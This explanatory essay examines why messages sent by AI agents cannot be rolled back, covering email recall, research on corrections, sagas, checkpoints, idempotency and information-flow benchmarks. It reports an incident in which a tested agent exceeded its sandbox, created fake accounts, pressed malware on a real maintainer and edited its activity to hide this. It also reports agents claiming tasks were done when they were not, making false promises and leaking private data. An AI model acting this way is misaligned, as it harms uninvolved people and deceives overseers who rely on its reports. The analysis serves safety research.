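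A recall can also draw attention to the email. The software originally deleted emails silently, and according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), people who had already read one were sometimes puzzled when it disappeared. Microsoft added an optional notice, which is off by default. A recipient who gets the notice learns that the sender wanted the email back, which may make her think harder about what it said.

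Email recall mostly fails outside the sender's organisation. Once another organisation's mail server has accepted an email, that organisation has its own copy, and the standard email protocols give the sender no command to delete it. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced a partial exception for when both organisations use Exchange Online. The receiving organisation has to switch the feature on and add the sender's organisation to a list of trusted ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out that a sender still can't recall an email sent to a Gmail or Proton address.

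Two companies that trust each other in this way in effect share a rollback boundary that includes both companies' mailboxes, but they must have agreed to it before the mistake. It doesn't cover customers with personal email addresses. The "undo send" button in many mail programs can't recall delivered email either, because it only works during a short delay before sending.

An agent's software could reasonably use recall as the compensating action for an internal email. It should then record that the email was deleted and not assume that nobody read it.

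### What people go on believing after a correction

In an earlier example, an equally credible correction lowered a supplier's belief that a contract was cancelled from 0.9 back to 0.5. That calculation assumed the supplier would follow Bayes' rule exactly. Psychologists have tested how real people respond to corrections, usually with a short news story. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes the standard method. Participants read 10 to 15 statements about an event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable materials, and a later one corrects it. The researchers then ask questions such as why the fire spread so quickly, and count how many answers still rely on the corrected detail. Psychologists call reliance on misinformation after a correction the continued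 influence effect.

On average, corrections remove most of the effect of misinformation. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a small influence remained after a correction. The correlation was −0.05, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size.

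Even when the average is small, many people can still use a claim they know to be wrong. In an experiment in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 27 percent of participants who received a plain correction remembered it but still referred to the misinformation in at least one answer. The figure was 23 percent when the correction attributed the false claim to an error, and 28 percent when it attributed the claim to a lie. In each group, between 36 and 44 percent of participants remembered the correction and never referred to the misinformation.

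Walter and Tukachinsky also find that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, which favours sending a follow-up from the same address as the agent's original email. Corrections work less well when the original source was credible, and when the claim was repeated or time passed before the correction. An official company email is a credible source, and an agent that sends the same wrong figure in three weekly updates makes that figure harder to correct.

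Researchers agree less about whether corrections work on scientific topics, such as vaccines. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2023) analysed 205 effect sizes from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, and concluded that corrections were on average not successful. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations in the right direction, but the confidence interval (−0.06 to 0.43) included zero. Butler and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The warehouse fire results are probably a better guide to correcting a business email, because people often have strong prior views about vaccines but few have any about whether a supplier's contract will be renewed.

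There is only weak evidence that false claims about a person are especially hard to correct, such as when an agent wrongly tells an outsider that a customer has missed a payment. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which one negative claim strongly damaged people's impression of someone. After a retraction, one experiment found a small remaining effect and the other two found none. The combined results gave no conclusive evidence of a remaining effect.

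Courts face a harder version of the problem when a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not necessarily remove the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling.

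The jurors' task differs from that of the people reading about the fire because inadmissible evidence can be true. A judge may exclude a confession because the police obtained it illegally, which gives jurors a legal reason to ignore it but little reason to doubt it. A company that asks a supplier to disregard an accurate email about its plans has the same problem as the judge but lacks the judge's authority.

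These studies support correcting false claims promptly. They show that corrections can work, but not that a corrected customer will think exactly as she did before reading the false claim. Most participants had nothing at stake in the stories they read, whereas a customer waiting for a refund has a reason to remember the correction and perhaps to resent it.

### A maintainer who did not believe the messages

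Sometimes no correction is needed because the recipient never forms a false belief. In July 2026, agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, contacted real people without authority. They were supposed to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

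According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

The most serious case involved the maintainer of an open-source project on GitHub who had no connection with the test. The agent created several accounts, using one to propose a malicious change to the project's code and the others to press the maintainer to approve it. After someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent as telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer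 refused the change.

The agent also sent other people messages and files through a file-transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users it had dealt with. The maintainer could learn from the notice who had been behind the accounts, but couldn't recover the time spent arguing with them. Someone who has been through this may also trust newcomers less, including honest ones.

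*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) stated that the incident had caused no real-world harm. The recipients deserve most of the credit for this. In its earlier report, AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Other agents were less cautious about what they read. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

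### When a customer relies on a chatbot

If the recipient believes a message and acts on it, a correction can change her next decision but not the one she has made. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an example in which the sender was an automated system.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto on that basis. The airline did not actually give the reduction for trips already taken, and it refused the refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading.

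The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires, among other things, that the customer reasonably relied on an inaccurate statement and lost money as a result. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and its argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal reasoned that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

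The correct policy was online the whole time, one link away from the wrong answer, but it didn't work as a correction because Moffatt didn't see it before buying the tickets. If the airline had sent a clear correction before the purchase, Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare first or chosen another airline. By the time the employee admitted the error, the airline could make up for it only with money.

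Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, but reliance also matters outside Canada. In the United States, a court can enforce a promise even without a contract if the person who made it should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court can also limit the remedy, for example to what the person who relied on the promise lost by doing so. A company that withdraws a promise before anyone relies on it is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that withdraws it afterwards.

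### The refund email, step by step

The agent in the outage example promised a customer a refund by email. Suppose the refund is $200 for a faulty order, company policy does not allow it, and the agent had no authority to offer it. An engineer who restores the checkpoint may find nothing to reverse in the payment system, because no money has moved. If the agent had also issued the payment, the company could try to get the money back. Neither restoring the checkpoint nor recovering the money deals with what the customer now expects or what she does because of it.

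As before, the customer reads the email and drops her dispute with the bank over the charge. This time she also spends $180 on a replacement from another shop. The table shows what the company's correction can achieve at different times.

| When she reads the correction | What it can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the first email | She never comes to expect the money | Her ignorance of the mistaken promise |
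| After she believes the promise, before she acts | Most or all of her earlier belief about the refund | Her earlier view of how reliable the company's emails are |
| After she withdraws the dispute | Her chance to ask the bank to reopen it | The bank's earlier decision to close it, if it will not reopen it |
| After she buys the replacement | Her chance to return it, if the shop allows this | The choice she would have made without the promise |
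| After the bank's deadline for disputes | Her expectations from then on | Her right to dispute the charge |

The company could instead keep the promise. If it pays the customer the $200, her expectation turns out to be correct, and she has no reason to regret a decision she based on it. Paying doesn't restore the earlier state, but it may be the best repair available, and it may cost less than a dispute over whether she reasonably relied on the email.

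### Promises that no tool can carry out

A company can't always keep its agent's promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that are impossible from the start. For example, a chatbot with no scheduler can't keep the promise "I will remind you tomorrow" because it won't run again until the user writes.

Tang and colleagues distinguish several ways an agent's promise can fail. The agent may lack a tool for the action, such as sending an email, or it may not be running at the promised time. It may also promise that a colleague will call back when it has no way to ask one. Even when the right tool exists, a promise can fail if the agent doesn't call the tool in the same turn. Tang and colleagues call such a promise *unanchored*. A false claim that the action is already done is worse, such as "Reminder set" when the agent hasn't set one.

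The promise in the refund email can be checked against the agent's tool calls. If the agent successfully called a refund tool in the same turn, the promise is backed by an actual refund. Otherwise, it depends on someone at the company noticing it.

The researchers tested models on 293 requests that invite a promise, such as requests for reminders, callbacks or task monitoring. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 45.9 percent of responses. Most of the failures were empty promises (37.2 percent of responses), and the rest were false claims (8.7 percent). A much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4 percent. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked.

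The 45.9 percent is probably somewhat too high, because the automatic checker sometimes misclassified an honest refusal or a question as an empty promise. The lower bound is 31.5 percent if we count all such disagreements with human reviewers as correct responses and ignore the failures that the checker missed. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol has a different weakness because that model was also the judge.

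Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The first gave the model facts about its situation, such as that it runs only when the user writes. The second added instructions, including never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures, with no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of requests it could have met, with a scheduler |
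|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting did best, but it has to happen before the user sees the reply. The same words sent a minute later would be a correction, and by then the user might have decided not to set an alarm. Rewriting only replaced a false promise with an honest statement that no reminder existed. It didn't make the models use the scheduler they had.

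The study counts promises but doesn't follow what users do next, so it can't show how often an empty promise leads to a loss. A user who expects a reminder to pay the rent may remember anyway. If she forgets, the landlord charges a late fee, and an apology from the chatbot won't cancel it.

### The false tweet about the White House

In the examples so far, the person who acted had read the message. In a financial market, one trader who reacts to the message changes the price, and others respond to the price without seeing the message.

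At 1:07 pm New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. Share prices fell by about 1 percent within roughly three minutes, briefly reducing the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by about $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

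The denial corrected people's beliefs almost perfectly, but it did not reverse the trades they had made in the meantime. Suppose an investor sold 1,000 shares at $99 during the fall and bought them back at $100 after the denial. She would own the same shares as before, and market prices would be the same as before, but she would have lost $1,000. The buyer of her shares, who may never have heard of the tweet, would have gained it.

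Stock exchanges cancel some trades, returning the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) therefore slightly overstates its point when it uses trades as an example of digital actions whose consequences spread through human institutions and cannot be undone. An exchange can cancel a trade because everyone who trades there has already accepted its rules, much as two companies must agree to cross-company email recall before they need it.

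The American rules cover "clearly erroneous" trades, which have an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the name of the security, typically because a trader typed an extra zero. A member firm normally had to ask for a review within 30 minutes. Under the rules in force in 2013, the exchange looked mainly at how far the price was from the last one before the trade. During normal trading hours, the difference had to be at least 3 percent for shares worth more than $50, 5 percent for those between $25 and $50, and 10 percent for cheaper ones. If 20 or more stocks were affected together, the threshold rose to 30 percent.

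The investor's sale at $99 would have stood, because it was only 1 percent below the earlier price of $100. Its terms also contained no error, since she meant to sell 1,000 shares at about that price. Her mistake was to believe the tweet, and the rules do not cover mistakes about the news. If they did, anyone who regretted a trade could blame something they had read, and no buyer could be sure of keeping what they had bought.

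Even cancelling a trade does not put everyone back where they were. A buyer may already have sold the shares, or used them to offset a risk in another market with its own cancellation rules. If an investor was about to buy but stopped when the price fell, she made no trade, so an exchange has nothing to cancel for her.

American exchanges have since relied less on cancelling trades. Price bands now block most trades priced too far from recent trades, and since 2022 the exchanges have reviewed fewer trades afterwards. A fall of 1 percent is well within the bands, so they would not have stopped the investor's sale either.

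## How sagas and checkpoints perform when an agent sends a message

In *GoEX*, an early proposal for making agents' mistakes recoverable, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a misdirected email as their main example. A user asks an assistant to email their boss, but the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand, so the agent should act first and the user should be able to reverse it. Their software, also called GoEX, therefore pairs undo with "damage confinement", which limits what an agent can do where no undo exists.

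Patil and colleagues use damage confinement for email because sending an email "isn't really reversible". For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. For Slack messages, Patil and colleagues use undo because the agent can delete them, although anyone who has read a deleted message still knows what it said.

GoEX confined the agent coarsely. It looked for the name of a service in the user's request and gave the agent credentials for that service only, so a request to send a message would not expose the user's bank account. But in the paper's example the user asked for an email, so the agent would have had permission to send one and could still have sent the sensitive email to the wrong person. For an unfamiliar action, GoEX could ask the language model to propose an undo and then record whether it worked. This was meant to limit the model to one mistake per action,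 but even one is too many if the action sends out a medical file.

Two years later, few researchers had built even the undo half. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks. They found a rollback mechanism in 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that revert a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task or undo an effect on the outside world, and Ding and colleagues consider the last kind the rarest. None reported how often recovery succeeded. The count of 27 is approximate, because two rounds of labelling on 236 of the works agreed on only 82 percent of the labels for what each work covered. It is also weak evidence about agents that keep nothing between tasks.

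### Five ways to abandon a task with an email in it

Mohammadi and colleagues tested directly what happens to an email when its task fails, as part of their work on Atomix, which decides when an agent's actions become final. The task mixed reversible steps with an email. The researchers made it fail in five ways, 100 times each, so the email should not have gone out in any of the 500 trials. A tool could fail or a call could time out. The data behind the agent's plan could change before it finished, or a final check could reject the task. In the remaining trials, the agent pursued several plans at once and chose a different one. The messages went to a real mail or webhook receiver that could add records but not delete them. (A webhook is an automatic message from one program to another.)

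The table shows how many of these invalid messages got out.

| Method | Tool failure | Timeout | Stale data | Final check | Other plan chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transaction layer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Saga | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Gating, email labelled reversible | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
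| Gating, email labelled correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no transaction layer, the email leaves as soon as the agent calls the mail tool, and nothing that happens to the task afterwards can recall it. A saga also lets each step take effect at once, and no compensating action can unsend an email. The saga released nothing when the final check rejected the task, probably because the check came before the email step.

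After a tool failure or a timeout, checkpoint replay restored the saved state and ran the steps again, which sent the message again. The other three failures presumably did not lead to a retry. A checkpoint does nothing to hold back the first copy of a message, so these results don't show that checkpoints are twice as safe as sagas for email.

Gating released no stray emails because it holds the email until the task has passed its checks, and all five failures came before that point. Two older methods also released none when the researchers configured them to hold the email. In a separate test, one of the two was configured only for database changes, and it released the email from every plan the agent did not choose. Sagas did the same, and the number of stray emails grew as the agent tried more plans. With 16 plans at a time, 200 trials produced 3,000 stray emails.

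When the researchers labelled the email as reversible, Atomix treated it like a hotel booking and sent it at once. People would rarely give an email tool that label, but they could easily give it to a calendar tool that notifies every guest. Atomix would then run the tool immediately and try to reverse it later.

Each method also delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where the email was valid, so gating did not score zero simply by never sending anything.

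The experiment is good evidence of how the methods work, but not of how often bad emails escape in practice. Every combination of method and failure in the table gave the same result in all 100 trials. The saga's 80 percent means that messages escaped in four of the five kinds of failure, so it depends on which kinds the researchers chose. A company's rate would depend on how often its tasks fail in each way and where the email comes in the task. A saga that always sent its email last would let far fewer bad emails escape. Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the older methods, so commercial products may behave differently.

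In this test, "invalid" means that the task failed, not that the email said something wrong. If the agent addresses an email to the wrong customer and the task otherwise succeeds, gating sends it. In another test of 22 tasks with invalid content, Atomix let all of them through by itself and none with an added content check.

### Recovering stored data

Checkpoint replay performs much better when it only has to recover state. Mohammadi and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 handle customer requests for a simulated shop, with a 30 percent chance of a fault on each tool call. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no stray or duplicate changes. Atomix succeeded on 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoint replay on 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a larger test with a 10 percent fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint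 replay in 61, which was also a statistical tie. The faults lowered their success rates only slightly, since each completed only six of ten tasks when there were no faults.

The saga had a clean success rate of only 7 percent in the 30-task test. It seems to have had the most trouble with calls that took effect but returned an error. Compensation may also put the shop's records back in order without finishing the customer's request, and the test required both.

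Atomix outperformed checkpoint replay, which it had previously tied, when the researchers added a confirmation message to the task and had four agents compete over two orders. With a 30 percent fault rate, 65 percent of Atomix runs had no errors, compared with 25 percent for checkpoint replay and 24 percent for the saga. Some of that gap comes from agents overwriting each other's changes, so the messages alone don't account for all of it.

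The 2025 deletion of a database by Replit's agent was also a loss of state. The agent said the data couldn't be recovered, but it could, because it still existed in a form the system could restore. An agent's report about whether an action can be undone is weak evidence.

### Restored agents that send again

Restoring an agent can also lead to new releases. The agent loses its record of everything it did after the checkpoint, including any message it sent, and may do the work again.

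*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated bank transfers. In its example, an agent sends $500 to a payee with a random reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeated requests. The payee's own receipt service then crashes the agent, and the software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no memory of paying, so it sends the money again with a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a new payment. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore did. The experiment deliberately placed the checkpoint just before the transfer, so it doesn't measure how often such badly timed restores happen.

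Duplicate detection generally assumes that a program will repeat its request exactly. A language model often doesn't, even on settings meant to make it predictable, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

Restoring a checkpoint can also cause an agent to send a second, conflicting email. Suppose the agent in the outage example emails the customer a promise of a $200 refund. An engineer then restores the checkpoint and lets the agent continue. The agent finds no record of its reply, so it emails her again, this time offering $150. A filter that looks for identical messages lets the second email through. The customer would have learned little from an exact copy, but from the new version she learns that the company has considered two different amounts.

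Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated actions from users of 12 agent frameworks, which are software for building and running agents. Users of one framework, CrewAI, reported that it ran a task twice and sent the emails again.

Frameworks can repeat completed actions even when no language model is involved. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) used scripted steps to test how five frameworks resume after an interruption. CrewAI repeated completed work after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation promised otherwise. LangGraph remembered completed work after a planned pause but repeated some of it after a crash. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that earlier steps may run again and tells them to make those steps safe to repeat, but developers cannot make sending an ordinary email safe to repeat. All five frameworks behaved differently, so moving an unchanged agent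 from one to another may cause it to start sending duplicates.

When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, nearly all of them carried out the action, even though a person had approved it only once. Khan fixed this with a shared record that let only the first process continue.

### When nobody knows whether the message left

An agent may also send a message twice even without a checkpoint restore, because it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. Suppose it asks a mail service to send an email and the request times out. The service may never have received the request, may still be working on it, or may have sent the email but its reply got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

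Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine recent models tasks on six simulated services, including email, and told them to do everything exactly once. When a service had carried out a request but its reply was missing, the stronger models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56 percent. With email, an agent might check the Sent folder, find nothing and send the message again, and the first copy would then go out as well. For these slow requests, the rate ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7.

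More careful checking would not solve this. Li proves it by comparing two situations. In the first, the service never carries out the original request, so an agent that always completes its task within a time *T* must resend by then. In the second, the service carries out the original request after a delay *δ*, and the Sent folder takes a further time *λ* to show it. If *δ* > *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same things in both situations until it resends. It therefore resends in both, and in the second the customer gets two emails. The proof assumes that the service cannot recognise a repeated request.

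Waiting before checking works if someone knows the longest possible delay. Li tested delays from 40 seconds to two hours. A rule that waited an hour before checking and resending led to exactly one action in 84 percent of runs, but the average run took 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys worked better. An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can discard repeats, like the numbers on Gray's deferred actions. When every service accepted keys and software attached them automatically, 94 percent of runs with the same delays had exactly one action, and the average run took 1.5 minutes. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry. A restored agent could easily make up a new key, as it did with the bank's reference number,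 so the key needs to be stored where the restore does not erase it.

A key helps only if the receiving service uses it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 tasks in which the service's reply went missing. Retrying without a key produced duplicates in 53 percent of trials. Attaching keys reduced this only to 45 percent, because three of the 12 services used them. One of those three, a messaging service, produced no duplicates. The email service in Li's test did not accept keys until the researcher added support for them.

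An unreliable way to check whether an action has already been taken can be worse than none. When the stronger models in Li's study could not look up past actions, they referred 87 percent of cases to a human operator and produced duplicates in 13 percent. When they could look, they duplicated about 30 percent of the actions that were unsafe to repeat, because they relied on a search that could not show requests still in progress.

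Many programs automatically repeat a failed request without notifying the model. When Li added this feature, the share of runs without duplicate or missing actions fell from 72 to 50 percent. Across the main experiment, agents were no more careful with emails and comments, which they could not take back, than with reversible actions. They repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6 percent of uncertain cases, compared with 6.3 percent for reversible actions, a difference that could be due to chance. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to contact the customer.

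Some recovery software records that an outcome is uncertain instead of assuming success or failure. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that marks a request as "unknown" if it went out and no confirmed result came back. After a restart, the system may ask the service for a receipt, if the service offers one, but does not simply send the request again. Zhu and colleagues likewise accept that some tasks must stay unresolved or go to a person. That person can ask the mail provider for its delivery log. If the provider has none, the person can ask the customer, but asking reveals that the company doesn't know what its agent sent.

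## Specifications and tests that cover what others learn

An agent that emails a customer twice may leave the company's database exactly as it would be after one email. A specification or test that covers only stored data will miss the mistake.

### What a modifies clause covers

A procedure's specification often includes a *modifies clause*, which lists the stored data the procedure may change. A verifier, a program that checks code against its specification, rejects the procedure if it could change anything else.

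Separation logic, a method of reasoning about programs that John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a *frame rule* for the same purpose. In simplified form:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

Here {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before program C runs, Q is true afterwards. The star joins facts about separate parts of memory. A programmer can therefore prove C correct by looking only at the memory it uses, its *footprint*. Any fact R about the rest of memory will still be true after C runs. If C uses only the stock count, it can't change a customer's address.

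Suppose a patient's agent uses this procedure to find a doctor, searching under the patient's own account:

```
procedure find_specialist(patient)
  modifies: nothing
  query := patient.diagnosis + " specialist Leeds"
  return web_search(query)
```

The variable `query` disappears when the procedure ends, so it doesn't count as a change. The verifier accepts the procedure if it treats a web search as a read. The patient's record is unchanged, but the search provider has received "epilepsy specialist Leeds". The frame rule correctly guarantees that the stored diagnosis is still epilepsy, but it doesn't cover who knows the diagnosis.

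An obvious repair is to treat whatever the agent sends as stored data too. A list called `sent` records every outgoing message and query with its recipient, and programs can add entries but never change or remove them. A web search now modifies `sent`, so the verifier rejects `find_specialist` until its clause reads `modifies: sent`.

Anyone reading the clauses can now tell which procedures may send something. The log also prevents a false claim of undo, because a restore can assign old values to files and database rows, but no assignment can shorten `sent`. If the specification requires a failed task to leave everything as it was, including `sent`, the verifier will reject any program that might send a message and then fail. All of this depends on correct tool specifications. If a calendar tool's specification omits the notices it sends to guests, the verifier will miss them too.

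The repair doesn't cover what a message reveals. The clause `modifies: sent` allows "epilepsy specialist Leeds" just as it allows "specialists Leeds", since each adds one entry. A programmer could add a condition that no entry may contain the diagnosis, but "seizure clinic Leeds" would pass. A longer list of forbidden words wouldn't help if the agent searched only on behalf of patients with epilepsy, because the fact that it searched would reveal the diagnosis.

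### Two runs that differ only in the secret

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a stronger requirement, *noninterference*, in 1982. SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. For a secret, this means that an observer must see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret.

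The table applies this test to three versions of the search.

| Version | Query for epilepsy | Query for asthma | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the condition | "epilepsy specialist Leeds" | "asthma specialist Leeds" | Violated |
| Never names the condition | "specialists Leeds" | "specialists Leeds" | Satisfied |
| Searches only for epilepsy | "specialists Leeds" | No query | Violated |

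The second version fetches the full list of specialists and picks the right one on the patient's computer. For a patient with epilepsy, it sends the same query as the third version and leaves the same stored data. Even a complete record of that run would not show which version the agent was using. An auditor would also need to know what the agent would have sent for a patient with asthma.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states this in general terms. A *trace property* is a set of runs, so a checker can test each run separately for membership in the set. "Never sends more than three queries" is a trace property, but secure information flow is not, because whether a run is acceptable depends on the program's other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*.

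A verifier can check an ordinary program by analysing two copies with different secrets and confirming that their outputs always match. A language model is harder to check because its output can vary by chance even when the secret stays the same, so a tester has to run it many times with each secret and compare how often each output appears. Shahriar and colleagues did roughly this in their experiment with website choices.

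### Deciding what an agent may release

Strict noninterference would also stop the agent from booking the appointment, because the specialist needs to know the diagnosis. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. Once an agent had used a tool that might read secret data, it could no longer use any tool whose effects an outsider might see.

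A *declassification policy* makes exceptions by stating what the agent may release, to whom and when. For the appointment, it might allow the specialist's clinic to learn the diagnosis once the patient has confirmed the booking, and the search provider to learn only the town. The two-run test still works if it compares only runs that have the same values for the information the policy allows the agent to release. The clinic must not be able to distinguish patients with different diagnoses before confirmation, or two patients with epilepsy who take different medicines after it.

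Someone could write such a policy for software that only books appointments, but a general assistant may get a request that nobody foresaw. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) argues that no rule written in advance can cover every context. Its benchmark, PrivacyBench, contains 986 sequences of tasks involving email, calendars, notes and social media. In one, the owner of some rare plants needs a sitter, who should get the door code and the care guide but no other sensitive facts from the owner's files. A rule against sending door codes would make the task impossible, while a rule allowing them "when necessary" would leave the decision to the agent.

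What a phrase reveals also depends on what the recipient already knows. "Medical hardship" is vague to most creditors, but a hospital that is owed money can look up the patient's records. In another of Staab and colleagues' tests, a meeting agenda never mentioned a confidential audit, but the manager under review could infer it from references to "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure. A policy that covered such cases would have to include the background knowledge of everyone the agent might write to.

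### Benchmarks that compare databases

Many tests of agents don't check for release at all. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, test customer service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. When a conversation ends, the benchmark compares the database with the correct final version. It also checks that the agent's replies included any information the task required. The score is the product of the two results:

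score = (database matches) × (required information present)

Suppose a customer returns a lamp. The agent records the return correctly and tells her the refund amount, but also reads out the address of another customer with the same name. The database matches and the reply includes the required amount, so the score is 1 × 1 = 1. The formula doesn't subtract for extra information. Looking up the other customer's record doesn't lower the score either, because reading leaves the database unchanged. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may be necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

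Later versions can check more. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allows five kinds of check, one of which compares the conversation with a statement in plain English. A designer could use this check to require that the agent never mention another customer's address. But each task uses only some of the checks, and the telecom tasks check only the final state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that most tasks leave the additional checks out of the main score.

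*τ-Knowledge* (2026) sets its tasks at a bank, where the agent must find the rules in 698 documents. The benchmark keeps the whole conversation as part of its state, but the score depends on the final database. This score can still catch some procedural errors. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, describes a task in which skipping a step or taking the steps in the wrong order produces the wrong final database. A message that tells the customer too much doesn't change the database, so a designer can't make the score catch it this way.

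Reading the full record of a run often reveals problems that the score missed. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a language model to check τ-bench runs by three models. In 27 to 78 percent of the runs that had passed, they found violations, such as an agent misstating company policy or claiming to have done something it had not. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, all three models in Cao and colleagues' study got full marks for protecting personal data. These studies are good evidence that the score misses many violations, but not that the agents leaked information.

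PrivacyBench provides that evidence because it scores the task and the leak separately. Without special protection, agents based on six models averaged between 0.85 and 0.97 on the tasks, where 1 is perfect. Between 85.6 and 92.3 percent of their leaks happened in steps where the agent did what the user wanted. So the agents were roughly as likely to succeed when they leaked as when they didn't, and the task score was almost useless for detecting leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.964 on the tasks but leaked something in 62 percent of the sequences.

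### Benchmarks that record what agents send

PrivacyBench gives each sensitive fact a list of the people allowed to know it and hides that list from the agent. A language model then reads every action that changed something or contacted someone, looking for facts that reached a person not on the list. The benchmark's tools are limited to mail, calendar, notes and social media, so it would not catch the patient's web search.

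*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) can record more channels, seven in all: final replies, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. Each of its 1,000 scenarios has between 21 and 39 private fields, of which the task typically requires three. A scheduling agent, for example, may need a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The software searches for planted markers and known formats such as card numbers, and uses a language model to find paraphrases. Paraphrases made up 82 percent of the leaks it found, so a filter that only matched patterns would have missed most of them.

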